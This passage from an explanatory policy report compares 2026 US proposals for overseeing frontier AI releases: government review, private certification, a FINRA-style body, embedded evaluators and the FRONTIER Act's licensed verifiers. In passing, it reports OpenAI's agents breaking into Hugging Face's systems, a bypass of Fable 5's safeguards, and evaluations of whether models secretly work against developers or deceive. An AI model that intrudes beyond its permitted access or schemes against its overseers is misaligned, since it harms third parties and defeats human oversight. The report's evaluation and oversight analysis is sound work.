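| CAISI+, from the Federation of American Scientists | The centre, initially under voluntary agreements | Warn the president; call emergency meetings | Release is unaffected |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with certified private assessors for periodic checks | Recommend changes | The developer may release without penalty |
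| Anthropic's framework | The developer and an independent evaluator | Seek fines, stop further releases or restrict existing models | In one option, emergency measures end unless a court upholds them |
| Sexton's vetting | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Keep the model from the public | Decisions to block have time limits |
| Rasser's agency | The agency, with third-party validation | Anything from a patch to an emergency order | The order lapses |

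Amodei asked for broader government powers in November. He wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial release, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Government agencies, private organisations that they license, or both would do the testing. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Regulators could extend the wait, as the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026). An authority with these powers would supervise AI development as well as access. Some in Congress consider this too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that humans can't control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO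 Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Their proposals relied on agreement among developers and gave governments no specific role, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The Trump administration has also preferred voluntary commitments so far. The president did say in September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but he didn't explain how it would work.

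### What the companies stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic are proposing rules for their own industry, and both would benefit from parts of them. Under its proposal, OpenAI would keep the final decision on its releases and face one national law on frontier safety instead of several state laws. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier models without a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour companies that already work with CAISI, including OpenAI.

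Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer and already does much of what its framework would require, so new rules would probably cost it less than some rivals. They would also bind competitors who might otherwise gain from its caution. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a sceptical article in the conservative magazine National Review, described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company, and reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The company also faces a newer commercial pressure. Before its stock market listing in November, it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

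The companies' commercial interests don't make their proposals wrong, and a company that wanted only to avoid oversight would be unlikely to propose that the government be able to block its products. But those interests suggest which clauses need the closest reading: OpenAI's right to release a model when CAISI is late, and Anthropic's option that stops an agency from acting on its own judgement.

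### Would a review slow releases?

A compulsory review can delay useful products, and Sexton concedes that government agencies can take years to make decisions while developers release new models every few months. Fable 5.2 came five months after Fable 5. A 30-day review that began after Anthropic had finished its own tests would have taken about a fifth of that time.

Rasser expects the actual delay to be much shorter, because the review would run alongside tests that developers already do. Companies could also plan for a scheduled review, which they couldn't do for the June shutdown. One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, told a court that losing access was making its business less viable. Rasser hopes that allied governments would eventually recognise the American review, so that developers wouldn't have to repeat it in each country.

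This is a good answer for a major new model. Leading developers have recently accepted longer delays voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The answer is less convincing for changes to an existing model. If the classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in June had needed a new 30-day review, customers would have waited longer and the delay would not have improved the older safeguards.

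A workable authority would therefore have to decide which changes to a configuration matter enough to reopen a case. OpenAI asks for clear thresholds but doesn't propose any. If the thresholds were too low, the authority would spend its time on routine updates, and if they were too high, a developer could get approval for a version with strong safeguards and weaken them afterwards. Baseline tests and past decisions would help in setting the thresholds, and one of the more practical reasons for a permanent authority is that it could keep records of both.

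### Would tests without power change anything?

Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that a law requiring testing may change little unless a bad result has consequences, because major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause, noted that developers could release a model whenever CAISI missed its deadline, so the testing requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The institute added that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch.

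The events of 2026 partly support both sides. UK AISI's progress towards a jailbreak did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5, but CAISI's favourable assessment of the safeguards preceded the end of the export controls. Advice seems to matter more when the recipient has the power to act and is still undecided.

Publishing its findings would give an evaluator some influence of its own. A developer that ignored a public warning from CAISI would have to explain itself to customers, and perhaps later to a court, since OpenAI's proposal would keep developers liable for severe harm without a blanket exemption. That pressure is useful against ordinary carelessness, but it works less well when the harm could be catastrophic or the developer thinks a rival is about to overtake it. Supporters of a standing authority worry most about those cases.

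CAISI's advice would not stay separate from government power for long either. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI's director would report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior cabinet official. A bad result from CAISI could prompt a Commerce Secretary to use export controls, as Lutnick did in June, without the deadlines, graded remedies or written findings that Rasser wants Congress to require.

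## The case for standards and certification

People who favour standards and certification also want to avoid a repeat of what happened in June, but by publishing the criteria beforehand and letting qualified private testers apply them. A developer could then plan for the criteria and know that its rivals faced the same ones. Supporters add that most of the relevant knowledge is outside government, and that several competing certifiers would revise their methods faster than one agency could revise its rules. Other countries could also recognise the same certificate, while a licence is normally valid only in the country that issues it.

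Ball (2025) turned these ideas into a detailed proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, fourteen months before the restrictions. Ball doubted that Congress would pay for a good agency. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, had too little money and outdated computer systems, although both parties supported its controls on AI chips. Ball expected certifiers to use AI for much of their work, and thought government agencies adopted new technology too slowly to do the same. Companies might share their secrets more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that could use them in an enforcement case. A single regulator would also attract lobbying from lawyers, teachers, doctors and others whose work AI threatens.

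The lobbying argument is stronger against a regulator for all uses of AI than against a small agency that deals with cyberattacks and biological weapons, because the small agency would have little to offer lawyers worried about AI. Ball doesn't argue that government is uniquely bad at hiring, and he accepts that the British and American AI safety institutes had recruited able staff.

### Protection from lawsuits

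Ball's system would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that can license private standards bodies. The commission judges whether each applicant has the technical and legal skill for the job and is independent of the industry.
2. Each licensed body publishes its own technical standards for safety and security.
3. A developer that wants a certificate applies to one of these bodies, which checks that the developer meets the standards and audits it once a year.
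4. While the developer holds the certificate, people harmed by a user's misuse of its models cannot sue it for damages, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The private body can withdraw the certificate if the developer breaks the standards. The commission regularly audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

Developers would join because American tort law, which lets people sue for injury or loss, probably already applies to some harms from AI, and nobody knows how courts will apply it. Judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would decide how careful a developer should have been. Victims also tend to sue whichever company has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on an Anthropic model. If Manus caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part.

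The protection wouldn't cover a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI would still have been liable when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply. Legislators could also remove the protection above a certain level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. This cap seems important for frontier models because the attacks that worried officials in June are among the most damaging kinds of misuse.

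Ball would certify the developer rather than each model, because developers make small changes to their models almost every week. This avoids having to decide which updates should reopen a case, as a government review would. But an annual audit of a company's practices reveals much less about whether one configuration is safe for a particular group of users. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 within five months, so both could have appeared between two audits.

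### Competing certifiers

Ball took much of the idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, the government licenses several private regulators in the same field. Each company must choose one but may switch, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. Ball makes participation voluntary, so the private system also competes with ordinary lawsuits.

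Suppose one certifier needs a month of manual testing to find a model's flaws, and another builds an automated test that finds the same flaws in a day. Developers will move to the second, and the first will have to improve or close. A government agency with outdated tests would not face this pressure. But developers might also move to a certifier that finds fewer flaws.

Ball's main safeguard against lax certification is collective punishment. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that certifier covers loses its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because another customer's disaster could expose it to lawsuits too. Ball also suggests making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, limiting how many staff come from the industry, and barring recent industry employees from certifiers'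 boards.

The threat of revocation is clever, but it works only if the commission is willing to carry it out. There are only about five frontier developers, so one certifier might cover two or three of them, and revoking its licence would punish companies that had done nothing wrong. Developers might reasonably expect the commission to hesitate. Giving those companies time to find another certifier would make the threat more credible but also less frightening. With so few customers, a certifier could also lose a large share of its income if one left. Ball expects specialised certifiers to emerge for start-ups and open models, but these would add little competition at the frontier.

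It would also be hard to tell which certifier was best. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by results, such as how often the models of developers they certify cause injury or property damage. This could work for fraud, which happens often, but a certifier that was careless about biological weapons might have a perfect record for years because biological attacks are rare.

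### RAND's four options

In RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) present options for AI security that vary in how far they rely on government. To develop these options, they studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that these systems had more gaps when the body in charge lacked resources or authority, or when the requirements, checks or enforcement were weak.

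| Option | Why a developer would comply | Who would check | Expected security | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Legal penalties, including suspension of operations | Government, through inspections and test attacks | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Government contracts | Third-party assessors | Medium | Medium |
| Industry consortium | Reputation | Third-party auditors and a consortium committee | Medium-low | Medium-low |
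| Self-regulation with government help | Market pressure | No common system | Low | Low |

The industry consortium is the purest form of certification of the four. A developer would register its model and assess its own security. An outside auditor would check this assessment, a committee would review the audit, and the consortium would list successful developers in a public registry. It would keep monitoring them and could suspend or expel any that failed to fix a problem.

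Mitch and colleagues expect the consortium to set fairly lenient standards, because strict ones would discourage companies from joining. But developers know which rules are practical, and might follow their own rules more faithfully than a regulator's. The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. They cover protection against theft, misuse and compromise, but not decisions about which customers may use a model. Even so, they suggest that certification alone gives developers too little reason to take part.

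Authorisation for federal use looks more promising for supporters of certification. Private assessors would do the periodic audits, but the government would create the incentive by buying only from authorised developers. The weakness is that a developer could avoid the audits by declining government work. Mitch and colleagues suggest that policymakers who expect AI to cause catastrophic harm may want a government-led system with strict standards.

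### Regulators who know the field

Another approach leaves testing methods to CAISI and decisions about each use to the regulators who already oversee that field. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, reported by MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte said CAISI's evaluations were essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wanted CAISI to focus on standards, which would help many industries adopt AI.

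A bank supervisor could use a CAISI test that measures how often a model leaks confidential data, and decide what rate is acceptable for a model that handles customers' accounts. The supervisor knows how much harm a leak would do and what other protections the bank has. A central AI regulator would have to learn the equivalent for every industry.

Obernolte and Kratsios both wanted Congress to make CAISI permanent. Obernolte thought it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency, and wanted a body with a long-term mission. The sector-based approach therefore includes a permanent government body with technical experts, but gives it no role in access decisions.

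The approach works less well for a model sold to the public, because no industry regulator oversees an anonymous user who wants to attack a hospital's network. Ball similarly argues that if criminals used AI agents to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, police would have to deal with each one, while the developer might have no duty to prevent the next. Obernolte may have come to see this gap too, since the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced six months after the hearing, would add assessments of the largest developers themselves.

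### Standards as protection for developers

Hurel argues in an article for RUSI that shared standards could protect AI companies from governments. Without them, each company negotiates access alone, and the government can press hardest on whichever is weakest at the time. Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse requests in June because the government had already labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon. Under a common standard, officials who demanded more from one company than from its competitors would at least have to do so openly.

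Hurel accepts that a standard wouldn't remove the pressure. Lutnick could use his export-control powers whether or not Anthropic had broken a published rule, and a certificate wouldn't have suspended them. A standard might have been more useful to OpenAI two weeks later, when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The company could have asked which criterion its models failed to meet, and customers could have judged the answer.

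Standards bodies often move slowly, so Hurel wants companies and governments to begin with a shared vocabulary for levels of access, minimum rules on disclosure, and published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner. Formal standards could follow. The criteria would draw on established information security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. Officials would then have to explain why a review needs 30 days and say whether they could do it with less access. A standing authority could use the same criteria, so this argument supports published standards more than private certification.

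Hurel also wants the criteria to work across borders. Ball thinks private certifiers would find this easier than governments, because they can operate in several countries at once. But the June letter barred all foreign nationals, so even a British or French company with an internationally recognised certificate would have lost access. Recognition abroad is useful only if the government that controls the exports honours it.

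### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently given outside evaluators unusually close access, though no law requires it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety evidence would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so the company cannot publish it. An evaluator can examine the evidence and publish its conclusions instead.

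Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to its internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive less information than METR but could still publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier while it reviews part of Anthropic's August risk report.

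OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each assessor will do. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning training run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish its findings.

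The terms vary considerably. The table draws on NDTV, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and press reports.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
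| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

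All three evaluators can tell the public when restrictions affect their work. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden information. Transluce will list the access requests OpenAI refused. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

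These rights are valuable, but readers can still miss out on much of the evidence. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment worried people who follow the field, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

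OpenAI's arrangements have attracted more criticism, because Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Transluce says its own access is not employee-like. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has a point about access, but evaluators have begun to standardise how they report their working conditions, and Transluce will use a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum to do so.

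### Access without legal powers

A private certifier without legal powers would face conditions similar to those these evaluators face, although none of them is issuing a certificate. METR has broad access at Anthropic, but its work at OpenAI will be narrower than the assessment it proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If METR certified both companies on these terms, the certificates would look the same but rest on very different evidence.

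Timing could also be a problem. Under its current agreement, Transluce can't publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can take its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but it couldn't publicly warn against releasing the model. A certifier meant to inform access decisions would need the right to report to the government before release.

A company can also end a voluntary arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. The terms Anthropic published in October, after Gyges wrote, address some of the worry about censorship, but they give METR no legal right to stay.

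Supporters of certification reasonably reply that a certifier can refuse to certify a developer that withholds evidence. If a certificate brings protection from lawsuits or access to federal contracts, that developer will lose something valuable. Today's evaluators have much less leverage, because a bad report mostly harms a company's reputation. A sufficiently valuable certificate might therefore get certifiers nearly all the access they need without a legal power to demand it. This approach would fail with a developer that preferred to do without the certificate, and such a developer might well be the one with the most to hide.

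Access doesn't guarantee a thorough examination either. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. AI has improved since the summer, but the episode is a reason for caution about Ball's hope that certifiers can use AI to keep up with the companies they check.

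### What the government would still do

Ball's proposal still gives the government a large role. A legislature would have to change liability law, the commission would license and investigate certifiers, and courts would still decide whether a developer had been grossly negligent. Ball also says a good system should encourage pre-release testing by the government for national security risks. In the sector-based approach, CAISI develops the methods and existing regulators enforce the rules. Even RAND's self-regulation option has the government share intelligence, test companies' defences and help to vet their staff.

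The voluntary designs don't give a private certifier the power to stop a release. If Ball's system had existed in June, a certifier could have withdrawn Anthropic's certificate after Amazon's finding, but Anthropic could have kept selling Fable 5 at the risk of more lawsuits.

Certification could determine who gets access to a model only if Congress banned the release of uncertified models or limited officials' power to restrict certified ones. Either law would need an exception for threats that emerge after certification, and someone in government would have to decide when to use it. Some proposals therefore put licensed auditors or an industry-funded body under a government supervisor.

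## The case for a government supervisor with private testers

Supporters of a mixed system want private bodies to test frontier models and government to decide what happens to them. They think private bodies are better suited to testing because it requires engineers who can earn about $1 million a year in industry, and methods that may need rewriting every few months. They would keep the legal power to withdraw a product or fine its maker with officials who answer to courts and voters. A government supervisor would license the private testers or approve their rules.

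The supervisor's main difficulty is overseeing specialist testers who usually know more than it does. If it accepts their findings without checking them, the testers hold the real authority, but repeating their work would require the same expensive engineers.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of its funding, the federal government would oversee it, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

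The body would choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it was made and whether or not people could download it. Its developer would voluntarily submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories. Once the process had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before release in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the process works, though that decision would give an advisory body the power to block releases.

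Benchmarks have a clear advantage over computation or revenue for defining the frontier, because they would cover a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. But a model's score also depends on its harness, so a model just below the threshold might cross it once someone gave it better tools. Hassabis expects the title "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, so while the duties are light, developers may be less inclined to tune models to stay below the threshold. The body would update its tests, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

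According to Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Google had adopted the FINRA structure in a June white paper, under the name "FARO". Like Hassabis, Google wants the rules to cover foreign models. In the long run, it wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. That would spare developers repeated reviews, but American officials would have to trust a Chinese approval of a Chinese model, which seems a long way off.

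### The Treasury plan

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to Eastland and Cook's *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Wall Street firms, which worry about cyberattacks, would help set the safety standards alongside AI companies. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but the president hadn't yet seen it.

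The SEC was a natural choice because it supervises FINRA. Fortune (2026) reported that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. That seems too strong, since the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the private body that sets reliability rules for the power grid. Thomas thinks a full version for AI would need a new law whichever agency was in charge.

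The plan has since stalled or dropped out of public discussion. In early September, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described it as under consideration and supported it, arguing that frontier AI moves faster than federal rule-making. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told a House committee later that month that large AI companies must not capture their regulator, because that would "stop innovation". This warning was hard to square with his sponsorship of an industry-backed regulator, although he was arguing for open models at the time.

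The president and the heads of six companies signed their voluntary accord the same month. It has no supervisor who could make a company act on what its auditors find. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. As of early December, the administration had not announced a decision on Bessent's plan.

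### How Thomas would build it

The fullest public design comes from Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office. Any company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the private body. The supervisor would control this threshold, because existing members would be tempted to set it to suit themselves, and would eventually replace it with a test of capability.

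The supervisor would be a new Commerce Department office that takes over CAISI's pre-release testing and coordination with other agencies. CAISI's work on standards, international cooperation and foreign models would stay in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no regulatory role. Thomas prefers this office to the SEC, which lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats.

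A board would run the private body, and independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so no company would have its own seat. An independent candidate would need votes from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto a candidate, but only the board could remove a governor. Thomas considers the board the best remaining protection from political pressure, now that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will.

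Technical staff would draft the rules with specialists on loan from developers. The board would vote on each rule, which would take effect only if the supervisor approved it. The supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. After Amazon's finding, for instance, it could have demanded a severity scale like the one Anthropic and its competitors are drafting. That scale would have bound every member, including those that didn't help write it.

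Examiners would audit developers' work, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. A model would have to pass a set of safety tests before anyone used it, even inside the company. The private body could order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would normally handle suspensions and large fines. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle, then go through a formal hearing. It could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

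Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because they want their rivals examined. The June events suggest that this rivalry would expose problems, since Amazon, which was developing its own models, reported the bypass. They also suggest that companies would dispute each other's motives.

The money would come from a levy on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to customers. These companies would also help enforce the rules on foreign models. A cloud provider could offer a closed foreign model only if the private body had certified the American version. The supervisor would keep a list of open models that had passed publicly funded tests, and a business that deployed one would have to swear that it hadn't weakened the safeguards. Thomas admits that this would work better for businesses than for individuals, who could still download an unlisted model.

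Thomas's design lacks an emergency procedure. It lets the supervisor suspend a model after release but sets no timetable, standard of proof or expiry date. Rasser's 72-hour review could fill this gap and seems compatible with the design.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency the same industry funding, high salaries and exemptions from slow procedures as a private body. But he argues that it never has, and that it has repeatedly given these advantages to supervised private bodies. Much of the case for a private body therefore depends on Congress not making an exception for AI.

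The private body might also become less independent of government. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC gradually took more control over the rules and decisions of the bodies it supervises. From the start, Thomas's supervisor could edit rules, veto governors, approve the budget and punish developers directly. Thomas would limit its edits to certain subjects and require public reasons and court review. If those limits failed, the private body would become a well-paid technical staff for a government authority, which some supporters of a standing authority might welcome.

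### Five problems

In a July article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy described five problems that any FINRA-style body for AI would have to solve. Nguyen was formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser. They think such a body could work, but want to separate jobs that Hassabis and Thomas would largely combine. People paid entirely from outside the industry would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering body. Institutions that serve the public interest would do the evaluations, for example RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights. Companies could then help pay for the tools without influencing what counts as a pass.

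Funding and appointments could both compromise independence. The three compare industry funding to the fees that credit-rating agencies took from the issuers they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas's levy is better than such fees because no developer could withhold payment or switch to a more lenient examiner. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power and also develop models, so some of the supervised companies would collect the levy. The industry governors could also block any independent candidate they found too tough, which Thomas accepts in return for a board that companies respect. Nguyen and colleagues would separate the supervisor from the industry more cleanly, but their proposal needs a steady source of money outside the industry. Congress is an obvious candidate, but Thomas chose a levy because he considers congressional funding unstable.

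An AI body would face a national security problem that FINRA never had, because its examinations would produce many secrets that foreign governments want. Its early access to every leading developer's models would also make it a prime target for spies. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that a small group with security clearances inside the intelligence agencies should advise on the design of tests but not write them. Ratings would be public, some findings would go only to the developer, and details of dangerous capabilities would be classified. Thomas would bar foreign companies from membership, partly because their staff couldn't get clearances, but he doesn't say how the private body would protect its systems or who could classify its findings. If officials could classify whatever they liked, the body's reviews might become as secretive as the current White House process.

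Thomas's design does least for legitimacy. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public interest groups, with protected funding for tests of privacy and other rights. Thomas would give civil society a say in choosing the first independent governors, but gives foreigners no vote and limits the body to catastrophic risks. The narrow remit probably makes the body easier to run and gives lobbyists less to fight over. But a British or Japanese regulator would have little reason to rely on a body in which its country has no vote.

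The design is much stronger on access and talent. Developers now grant access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Thomas would make examinations compulsory and pay engineers close to what industry pays. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the private body to sign off on an evaluation. An officer who refused to sign could take that licence to another employer, which might make refusing a little easier. Specialists on loan would still return to the companies they had drafted rules for, so the body would need the strict conflict-of-interest rules that Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

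None of these arrangements solves the problem of measurement. Leading models quickly reach the top scores on many benchmarks, test results often come without a stated margin of uncertainty, and models change after the test. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint for relying on evaluation and audit methods that don't exist yet. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuing monitoring, and state that early results are provisional. Thomas's audits fit this advice, but his requirement that each model pass a set of tests does not, because a pass describes only the version tested, at the time of the test. Customers and officials would probably treat a pass as final despite any caveats.

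### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan chose to license several testers instead of creating one body for the whole industry. They first released a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have set rules on transparency and audits and overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the limits on states made it harmful overall.

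In July the sponsors turned the draft's frontier rules into a separate bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that wants compulsory audits, had been wary of the draft but praised the new bill's narrower limits on states and strong auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the system would work like this:

1. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security sets minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and licenses private verifiers. Each verifier proposes its own tests, and gets a licence only if the Under Secretary finds its whole plan adequate.
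2. Each of the largest developers hires a licensed verifier and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff.
3. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
4. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has at most 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend or restrict the model.

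A developer that ignores step 4 faces a fine of up to $1 million a day, but the bill contains no clear duty to follow the verifier's advice. A developer could answer on time, decline every correction and keep selling the model. It would have to publish a redacted version of the report, and the Under Secretary could order a new assessment. Except in an emergency, the main pressure to make corrections would come from customers, investors and later lawsuits.

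Verifiers must also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after the developer's efforts to reduce it. An engineer can measure how often a bypass works, but deciding whether faster medical research justifies a small chance of a deadly attack requires political judgement. Supporters of a mixed system usually want elected officials to make such decisions.

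As in Ball's system, developers could look for a lenient verifier. The bill counters this by taking away a verifier's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing their licence would be the main penalty for careless work. The Under Secretary might be as reluctant to revoke licences as Ball's commission.

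Emergency orders could be unusually precise, applying to one configuration of a model and not to others. The Secretary could restrict particular users, purposes or channels of access, or restrict a model only while certain safeguards were missing. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then go to court. But the Secretary would only have to consult the Under Secretary, and could overrule the government's own expert.

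Amazon's finding in June would probably not have justified such an order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The public evidence about Fable 5 falls well short of that. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. But Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, and officials who gave a reason like that might still be able to use export controls.

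The bill handles limited releases better than Anthropic's framework does. A developer that released a model confidentially to customers for security reasons could delay its public report but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the day of release. The Under Secretary would also define which changes to a model require a new report. Over time, the office could learn a good deal from these reports, the verifiers' findings and developers' accounts of safety incidents.

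It is less certain that the office would have the staff to do so. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill establishes the office in one line of the definitions. The summary lists no funding for it, and the fees in the bill cover only the cost of registering developers. The system would also start slowly. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the licensing rules would be due in July, and developers might not have to hire a verifier until the second half of 2028.

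### Rival plans in Congress

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees when it was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), but the House had not passed it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

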